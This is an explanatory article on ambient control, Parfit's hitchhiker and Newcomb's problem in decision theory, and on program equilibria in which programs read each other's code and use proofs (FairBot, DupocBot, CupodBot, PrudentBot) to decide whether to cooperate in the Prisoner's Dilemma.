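# Ambient control and the trade-off between being simulable and being trustworthy

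## What do simulable, transparent and trustworthy mean?

An agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, is *simulable* when another party can compute in advance what it will do, by running a copy of it or analysing how it decides. The idea comes from decision theory and game theory, which study how agents choose and how their choices interact. Other parties act on their predictions, so a simulable agent's choice can have effects before the agent acts. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on decision theory, gave the name *ambient control* to an agent's influence on anything whose outcome depends logically on its decision, including other people's predictions. This influence can help the agent by making a promise believable, but it can also harm the agent if the predictor is a thief.

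The usual starting example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight, with only one other driver nearby. The traveller offers the driver a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But the traveller cannot lie without being betrayed by a blush or a tone of voice, and is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what they believe will be worse for them. Once home, the traveller would be worse off paying than not paying, and so would not pay. The traveller knows this and cannot hide it when promising the reward, so the driver sees that the promise is worthless and leaves.

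Parfit thinks the traveller cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even given what is at stake. People who know that they will not do something cannot decide to do it, and this traveller knows that no payment will follow. The traveller needed to be trustworthy, which for Parfit means "disposed to keep my promises even when doing so will be worse for me".

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on the story, now generally known as Parfit's hitchhiker. The fare is $1,000, death in the desert counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver is equally accurate with honest and dishonest answers, a hitchhiker who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. One who would not pay gets a free ride 1% of the time and dies otherwise, for an expected loss of $990,000. If the other assumptions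 stay the same, a hitchhiker who would pay does better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, argues that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough to raise the problem. Yudkowsky also points out that this driver has ordinary motives, unlike the forecaster in Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle in which a predictor puts money in one box only if it expects the person to leave a second box alone.

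### Four properties that come apart

The hitchhiker's problem involves being predictable, being open to inspection, being disposed to keep his word and being trusted. These four properties are easy to confuse.

The driver can foresee what the hitchhiker will do in the city, which makes the hitchhiker simulable, at least approximately. An agent is *opaque* if nobody else can compute its action in advance. *Transparent* is stronger than simulable in one respect, because others can inspect a transparent agent's whole decision procedure, as anyone can read a program whose source code is public. (Parfit uses "transparent" more loosely, for a person unable to deceive.) The driver can't inspect the hitchhiker's decision procedure and has only the hitchhiker's face to judge by. A track record may work just as well. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling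 another agent's decision procedure to judging that agent by reputation, and a bank that has watched a customer repay for twenty years can predict the next repayment without knowing how the customer thinks.

A program can also be open to inspection without being predictable. Someone who reads the code of a program that acts on a coin toss still can't predict its next action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two programs that are each built to work out what the other will do and then do the opposite. Depending on the details, they may loop forever and never move, even if someone has read both carefully.

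The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust an attitude that one party has towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the other party. A loyal hitchhiker with an unreadable face, stranded in the same desert, would pay the driver. But the driver cannot tell him from the many who would not, so she doesn't trust him, even though he is trustworthy, and leaves him to die. A swindler who has practised looking honest would get the lift because the driver would trust him.

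Philosophers disagree about how much more there is to trust than this. On some accounts, to trust people is just to judge that relying on them carries little risk. Annette Baier held that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray anyone. Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest, specifically the wish to keep a relationship going. Parfit's notion is stricter on this point. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheating would lose customers may count as trustworthy for Hardin, but for Parfit the shopkeeper must also be honest when cheating would be profitable.

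Prediction can leave less room for trust, because trust involves accepting some vulnerability. Past a certain point, the more someone monitors people, the less they can be said to trust them. A driver who could predict with certainty that the hitchhiker would pay would arguably not need to trust the hitchhiker. The games below need only a thin notion of trust, in which to trust an agent is to risk something on its keeping its word.

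### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study the temptation to break faith in its barest form through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the usual vocabulary staying silent is "cooperating" with the other suspect, and confessing is "defecting". A *payoff table* lists what each player gets from each pair of actions, with the row player's payoff first:

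| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *strategy* is a player's way of choosing an action. A *pure* strategy always picks the same action, and a *mixed* strategy picks among actions with set probabilities. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, and each player expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. In this game, defecting is always the best response. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting, which is always 1 + *q* more.

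A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players can use mixed strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Although both players can see that mutual cooperation is better, neither has a reason to switch to cooperation alone.

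Computer programs can also play the prisoner's dilemma, with each allowed to read the other before it moves. The encyclopedia's entry on the dilemma discusses the philosopher Peter Danielson, who asked how one would design a program to do well against many likely opponents in this setting. A program that always defects is completely simulable, because anyone who reads it can foresee its move. It is also plainly untrustworthy, and it earns only 1 against a copy of itself. A program that always cooperates is just as easy to foresee, and it never betrays the other player. It earns 3 with a copy of itself, but 0 against any program that recognises it and defects, which earns 5.

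Even a program that cooperates with some opponents may exploit others. One of Danielson's more successful designs, reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only with opponents that would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It cooperates with copies of itself but defects against an unconditional cooperator, because that program would have cooperated anyway. So an agent can be easy to read and entirely trustworthy and still do badly if its good conduct does not depend on anyone else's.

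### Leaders, followers and empty promises

In Parfit's hitchhiker, unlike in the case of the suspects, the two parties act in turn. David Hume described the same situation in the eighteenth century. One farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Once the first farmer's corn is in, he will have no reason to return the favour. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. With the payoffs above, the neighbour expects 0 from helping and 1 from not helping, so neither farmer gets the 3 that both could have had.

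Game theorists would call the promise to help tomorrow an empty promise. Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech*, for the 1994 economics prize, that Reinhard Selten refined Nash's idea by excluding equilibria that rest on threats or promises nobody would have an interest in carrying out when the time came.

Suppose, though, that the farmer who receives help first could fix a policy for the second day and let the neighbour see it. The farmer would then be the *leader*, the player whose commitment the other sees first, and the neighbour the *follower*, who picks a best response to it. The farmer has four pure policies to choose from.

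| Leader's visible policy | Follower's best response | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help whatever happens | Don't help | 0 | 5 |
| Never help | Don't help | 1 | 1 |
| Do as the follower did | Help | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | Don't help | 0 | 5 |

The leader does best by committing to return help for help. The leader here acts last, but is the leader because their policy is visible first. A hitchhiker whose face the driver can read is therefore also a leader, although the hitchhiker pays only after the driver has driven. The commitment also has to be conditional. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who can commit only to a fixed action gets 0 by committing to cooperate and 1 by committing to defect, which is no better than the ordinary equilibrium.

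All this assumes that the visible policy will determine what the farmer does on the second day. A visible intention does not guarantee this, because the farmer may sincerely intend to help but reconsider once the barn is full.

### Binding without a contract

The scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2005) describes *cooperative game theory* as starting from a set of potential binding agreements and the players' preferences over them. *Non-cooperative game theory* starts from the strategies open to each player, and covers situations where, in Mäler's account, the parties cannot make binding agreements. Non-cooperative theory also studies cooperation, but it does not assume that a court or anyone else can enforce a deal. Parfit's hitchhiker is a non-cooperative game because the driver has no means of collecting the fare. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that hitchhikers who would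 refuse to pay on arrival would do better if they could bind themselves beforehand.

Research on mutual prediction stays within non-cooperative theory and examines whether visible decision procedures could provide the binding commitments that the theory otherwise lacks. A program does what its code dictates, so if the code a player shows is the code that runs, the player is committed without needing a court to enforce it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use "program" for any commitment device that the other players can inspect, including company bylaws and government constitutions. Players can use such devices to adopt policies of the form "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate". Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be a program equilibrium, a pair of mutually readable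 programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn in advance what the other will do. When the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who may be simulated, the option to simulate makes possible equilibria that are better for both. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. In some other games, simulation leaves both players worse off because their cooperation depended on the simulated player being able to keep something private.

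The phrase "simulable or trustworthy" reflects a suspicion that whatever lets a partner check that an agent will keep its word may also let a thief work out how to exploit that agent. If the agent protects itself from the thief, the partner may be left with no basis for trust. Can an agent show a partner enough to earn trust without showing a thief enough to profit?

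## How can an agent influence another merely by being predicted?

Newcomb's problem isolates the influence an agent has through being predicted. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. The player chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes and left. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take one box ("one-boxers") average *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both ("two-boxers") average (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxers do better on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005, even though nobody can touch the boxes before the predictor fills them.

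### A program with nothing to adjust

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, rewrote the problem as a set of computer programs. The player is a program called agent(), which takes no input and outputs 1 for taking one box or 2 for taking both. The whole situation is another program, world2(), which also takes no input and outputs the player's winnings. Inside world2() a third program, agent2(), does the predicting. It computes the same output as agent(), but the two programs may not have a single line of code in common. The code of world2() gives these winnings:

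| | agent2() outputs 1 | agent2() outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **agent() outputs 1** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **agent() outputs 2** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Because the two programs always agree, only 1,000,000 and 1,000 can actually occur.

A control problem usually has an input that the controller can vary, such as a thermostat setting, and a rule for how the result depends on it. Here there is no such input, because the code of world2() fixes its output just as the definition of pi fixes pi's millionth digit. An agent that treated the place where world2() runs agent() as the input would take the prediction as given, find that outputting 2 adds 1,000 whatever the prediction is, and output 2. Then agent2() would also output 2, and the agent would win only 1,000.

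Another version of the program takes the action as an explicit input. The problem is the same, but the input draws attention away from agent2(), which matters just as much. Nesov therefore thinks the agent should work out what depends on its decision from the definitions of the world and of itself, rather than have the problem statement specify it.

An agent can do this by proving what follows from each of its possible outputs. If agent() outputs 1, then agent2() also outputs 1, the second box holds 1,000,000, and the player wins that amount. If agent() outputs 2, then agent2() also outputs 2, the second box is empty, and the player wins 1,000. By working through these cases, the agent proves that if agent() = 1 then world2() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2 then world2() = 1,000. Nesov calls such a statement a *moral argument*, meaning one whose proof justifies the agent in taking a particular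 action, here outputting 1.

In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since agent() outputs only one number, half of the moral argument is true merely because its condition is false. The agent normally can't tell which half before it decides. When it acts on the proof and outputs 1, it makes the first condition true, so the winnings must be 1,000,000 and the prediction must be 1.

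Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, turned this into a procedure, crediting Nesov with the underlying idea. The agent searches through proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if I output this, the world outputs that". It then picks the theorem with the highest payoff and outputs the matching action. Most of the theorems it finds concern actions it won't take, but the outcome in the theorem it picks has to occur, because the agent makes the condition true by taking the action.

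Nothing passes from agent() to agent2() here, and the prediction never changes from one value to another. Nesov chose the word "ambient" because this influence has no particular location. The agent affects the world wherever something follows logically from its decision, and part of its task is to find those places.

### Where the idea came from

Ambient control grew out of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and has to choose an output. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes Dai's agent as comparing whole policies, which specify an action for every possible observation. The agent picks the policy that would have the highest expected payoff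 if the algorithm always followed it.

Parfit's hitchhiker, once home, has nothing to gain by paying the driver. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that does best overall, counting the policy's effect on whether the driver stops.

Dai's theory didn't specify how its "mathematical intuition module" would work out what follows from each policy. The LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes ambient decision theory as a variant of UDT that replaces this module with first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematical proof. UDT emphasizes that an agent shouldn't let what it learns rule out things it can still influence, whereas ambient decision theory focuses on how an agent can influence what a fixed definition turns out to define.

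That second idea comes from a follow-up in which Nesov no longer required the world to be a program. Any set of axioms that defines a payoff is enough, and Nesov calls this definition the agent's *preference*. The agent works out how the payoff depends on its action by proving statements that link possible actions to possible payoffs. Decision theorists normally take that dependence as given, but here the agent has to derive it. In principle, anything with a precise definition could therefore be open to influence. The agent has no influence if it can derive only one payoff whatever it assumes about its action.

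### Proofs about actions not taken

This depends on the agent finding the right proofs. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it finds a proof that it will take the $5. Then it won't take the $10, so the statement "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, but only because its condition is false. If the agent proves that statement before it proves that taking the $10 earns $10, it will compare $5 with nothing and take the $5, which makes the original proof correct. Such a proof is called *spurious*. Every step in it is valid, but it doesn't show what the rejected action would have earned.

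Benson-Tilsen shows how such a proof can arise. Löb's theorem states that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "the agent takes the $5". An agent that knows it would find the bad proof about the $10 before the good one can use the reasoning above to conclude that if S is provable, then S is true. S is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the $5. The trouble comes from the agent knowing the order in which it searches for proofs.

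An outsider could exploit this. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that acts on a proof from elsewhere after checking that it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that leads it to take 5 when it could have had 10. An agent could also make this mistake without anyone trying to mislead it, if it starts with whichever actions seem likely to have short proofs. When the 10 comes only after a long calculation, the sensible proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious one can leave it out and may be much shorter.

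Nesov's remedy was a *diagonal rule*, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether its logical system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately, which makes the proven statement false. So if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such proof exists.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, used the rule to prove that an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The program for the world is enough to prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose the system also proved that taking one box yields 42. This would contradict the payoff of 1,000,000, so the system would have proved that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then apply the rule and take one box, which is impossible if the system is sound. So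 the system proves only the payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent takes one box.

Slepnev's agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any statement has a proof. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) sketches a version without one. Suppose the sensible proofs have length at most *L*. A spurious proof within the same limit could be combined with a sensible one to give a proof, only slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent avoids the action. The agent therefore has to apply the rule only to proofs up to about that length, although its designer must know *L* in advance.

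The rule keeps the agent from predicting its own decision outright, but the agent can still work out what would follow from each possible decision. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean that the agent can't predict it unconditionally but can predict it given an assumption about its own decision. The same distinction matters between agents. Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other (the subject of the next section) rely on conditional statements such as "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", and Nesov notes that removing all predictability would hurt both players.

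Benson-Tilsen proved that for one simple class of agents, this rule or something equivalent to it is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result, but calls it "not a wholly satisfactory solution". An agent that follows the rule deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

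Scott Garrabrant proposed separating genuine from spurious consequences by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case against this proposal. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. If the agent did take action 1, arithmetic would have proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. So there is a proof that taking action 1 yields 0. But nearly all mathematicians believe arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, action 1 would really have yielded 10.

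### Is "control" the right word?

Many philosophers think that one-boxers are making a mistake. Under *causal decision theory*, a person should judge an action by what it would cause, and nothing the player does now can affect what is in the boxes. If the second box is full with probability *q*, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *q*. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, but they say this is because the predictor chose to reward people who choose irrationally.

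Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. An agent following functional decision theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure, and therefore every accurate prediction of it, gave one answer rather than another. Schwarz imagines someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, with no chance of facing a similar threat again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", because this person is already being blackmailed.

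The case for ambient control is strongest where the prediction can't be wrong, as can be arranged in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. In Schwarz's version, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares about the other. Confessing is better for Twinky whatever the clone does, and Schwarz, a causal decision theorist, thinks she should confess. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

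Now suppose both twins are copies of one deterministic program, running on identical inputs in separate rooms. They will make the same choice, so each gets one year if they stay silent or five years if they confess. The argument for confessing compares Twinky's two options while holding the clone's choice fixed, but the clone's choice will match hers, so she cannot go free by confessing.

A causal decision theorist can answer that imagining Twinky acting differently just means imagining this one run of the program going differently while the rest of the world stays the same. This is coherent, but Twinky knows it won't happen, and it seems a strange basis for deciding how to spend the next five years. So the twin case shows that she should take the link between the two choices into account, but not that the link amounts to control. *Evidential decision theory*, under which an agent picks the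 action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, also favours silence here, without requiring that one twin control the other.

Schwarz has another objection that also applies to the twins. A decision procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it gives a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. If the procedure in fact takes one box, then from the supposition that it takes both we could prove that the second box is empty and also that it holds a million. Similarly, if both twins are in fact going to confess, then "if Twinky stayed silent, she would get one year" and "if Twinky stayed silent, she would get ten" are both true. Spurious proofs raise the same difficulty. The diagonal rule solves it for some idealised agents by ensuring that they can't prove which supposition is false, but nobody has a general account of how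 to reason about such suppositions.

An agent that wants a certain prediction, and whose predictor is accurate, can get it by choosing the matching action. Calling this "control" is misleading if it suggests that the agent sends a signal or changes the past. A reader of Schwarz's post mentions the philosopher John Leslie, who in 1991 used the term "quasi-causation" for a related case, in which someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone and so ensures that the clone kills one too. "Ensure" may be the better word. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* drops the talk of control and treats the same choices as ways of cooperating with one's past self, on the grounds that people will find the advice less absurd this way.

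The dispute matters less if an agent's program is chosen before anyone reads it. A causal decision theorist writing a program to play Newcomb's game would make it take one box, because the predictor will read the program before filling the boxes, so the choice of program causally affects what goes into them. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count such effects when comparing designs, and that selfish agents might well do better in a world like ours if they followed functional decision theory. An engineer could also change what the agents care about. If Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she would never do worse by staying silent, even according to causal decision theory. The two sides still disagree about what an agent should do once the prediction has been made.

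### Who decides what each answer earns?

Even if the agent does determine the prediction, it has no say in what the predictor does with it. In Newcomb's problem the predictor follows a known policy of filling the second box for those it expects to take only that box. It could have followed a different one:

| Predictor's policy for the second box | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both | Better choice |
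|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it if the prediction is one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One box |
| Fill it if the prediction is both boxes | 0 | 1,001,000 | Both |
| Always fill it | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | Both |
| Never fill it | 0 | 1,000 | Both |

The agent has exactly the same influence over the prediction in all four rows, since an accurate predictor always foresees whatever the agent does. But the best choice depends on the row, and in the last row the agent can't get more than 1,000 whatever it does. The agent settles which answer the predictor gets, while the predictor's policy settles how much each answer is worth. (If the agent can also work out in advance what the predictor will conclude, further difficulties arise, which a later section takes up.)

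The blackmail case works the same way. If a blackmailer threatens only people who are likely to pay, someone who would refuse will seldom receive a threat. If the blackmailer threatens everyone, refusing saves the victim $1 but ruins them. The victim's disposition determines the blackmailer's prediction equally well in both cases, so whether refusing is a good idea depends only on the blackmailer's policy.

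Newcomb's problem specifies the predictor's policy, whereas a driver in the desert or a blackmailer may choose a policy based on how the agent is likely to respond. Nesov drew a similar distinction in 2011 when asked whether the theory could handle Parfit's hitchhiker, replying that it gets the right answer to the extent that the case resembles Newcomb's problem, but that the available tools were "very brittle and hard to work with" to the extent that it resembles a game between two players.

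## How do programs that read each other manage to cooperate?

When two programs read each other before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, each predicts the other, whereas in Newcomb's problem only one side predicts. The best way to write one program depends on how the other responds to reading it.

Game theorists study this as a *program game*. It starts from a base game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from earlier. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs for those two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

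Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee had already analysed the same kind of game in 1984, as had J. V. Howard in 1988. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the economist Ken Binmore also imagined players who begin by exchanging their code, but thought cooperating would be irrational even then.

Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code, because the best response to such a program is to defect. But reading code also creates other equilibria, some of them much better for both players.

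### Cooperating with copies

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found the same short program. If the other program's text is identical to its own, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. (Programmers have a standard trick, called *quining*, for giving a program access to its own text.)

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the first player gets 1 at best. A player can get 5 only by defecting while the other cooperates. But a program that defects against CliqueBot must differ from it, and any difference makes CliqueBot defect too.

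Tennenholtz extended this to other games with a *folk theorem*, a result about which payoffs a game's equilibria can support. A player's *minimax* payoff is the most that player can get when everyone else tries to minimise it, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as everyone gets at least their minimax payoff. The programs that achieve this extend CliqueBot. Each plays its part of an agreed outcome if the other programs have the agreed text, and punishes them if they don't.

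The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Suppose Row's program always cooperates with the agreed partner, and Column's cooperates with probability 1/2. Row then averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. Row would prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation, but if Column's program defects against any other program, Row can get at most 1 by switching. Code that others can read therefore makes a bargain enforceable but doesn't determine which bargain the players will choose.

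CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares only text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of two programmers with the same idea. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs defect against each other. The players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is difficult for people who write complicated programs at different times.

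A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out itself and would treat two programs alike if they always behave alike. Later researchers call such programs "robust". Oesterheld says in the interview that robustness is an intuitive standard that nobody has turned into a formal equilibrium concept.

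### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof, in standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes putting a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

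FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using Löb's theorem, which was also behind the $5 mistake in the previous section. The theorem says that if we can prove in arithmetic that a proof of a claim would make it true, then we can prove the claim itself. For most claims we can't prove this in advance, because arithmetic can't be used to prove that its own proofs are reliable. FairBots are an exception because they act on the proofs they find.

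Take two FairBots written by different people in different programming languages. The argument goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate, because that is what its code does.
2. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first will cooperate, for the same reason.
3. A proof that both cooperate includes a proof about each one. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both really do.
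4. Arithmetic can establish all of this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Mutual defection looks just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation, but FairBot acts only on a proof of cooperation, so only cooperation is self-fulfilling.

The proof that the agents cooperate uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Critch and colleagues give roughly as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". If the agents could verify that sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and so they would cooperate. This is what the sentence claims, so it is true. This argument also verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate. The students had mistakenly expected the proof to contain a model of one program searching, which would contain a model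 of the other program searching, without end.

No computer can search every possible proof, so FairBot as described can't be run. Andrew Critch dealt with this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is the runnable form of FairBot and searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is 10, DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof is that short. If *k* is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate. They also form a program equilibrium, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its opponent can't get more than 3.

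The search could take impossibly long, because the time needed to go through all strings of text in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and that two DupocBots that tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Trying a known proof first helps only if the programmers know roughly what kind of opponent to expect, so they have to trade speed against tolerance for unfamiliar code.

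### When the benefit of the doubt backfires

DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot seems nicer, because it never defects against a program that would have cooperated with it.

Yet two CupodBots with a large enough *k* defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then become more transparent to each other, the expectation of betrayal can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues recommend that an institution adopt a policy more like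 DupocBot's before it becomes more transparent.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but couldn't prove it. The two programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. But this argument had a gap because the swap didn't extend to the rules for checking proofs.

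Duclaux and colleagues closed it in November 2026. They defined a proof system in which one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the action names throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Whenever DupocBot's search succeeds, CupodBot's mirror-image search succeeds too, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a defector. So for every *k*, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

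Intuition is a poor guide to these programs, even for experts. Critch and colleagues also described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". They set readers the easy exercise of showing that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone if its search is large enough. As with spurious proofs, defecting makes the statement true by making its condition false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, and so make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, whoever the opponent is.

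Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines in total, over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Twelve programs form 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself, and the researchers settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

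They also used a smaller set of eight programs to see which equilibria there are when everyone can read everyone. Mutual defection is still one of the possible outcomes. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players submit DupocBot at least one time in nine, and no other program appears in all of them. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. All of these populations ended up cooperating fully, usually with DupocBot living alongside an unconditional cooperator and a program that imitates tit for tat. A population made up only of unconditional cooperators would be easy prey for defectors, but no program in the set can earn more against DupocBots than they earn against each other. (Two of the pairings behind these simulations were among the unsettled ones. If they go the other way, about 96% of the populations reach full cooperation.)

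### Defecting against the unconditionally kind

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could have defected and earned 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests.

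PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent would treat a third party. Suppose a program of this kind uses only what it can prove about how its opponent will treat it. If it cooperates with FairBot, it can prove that both FairBot and the unconditional cooperator will cooperate with it. Since it can't tell the two apart, it has to cooperate with both. Checking how each would treat a defector shows which one cooperates conditionally.

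Some readers may think it wrong to take advantage of an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues respond with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something nastier but hasn't, so in a sense it is "cooperating", yet nobody thinks they owe it to the virus to infect their friends. The example is a good reason not to treat everything with an unconditional policy as a partner, but it is less persuasive when the unconditional cooperator is a person whose welfare matters. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperation program, PrudentBot is easy to predict but only selectively trustworthy.

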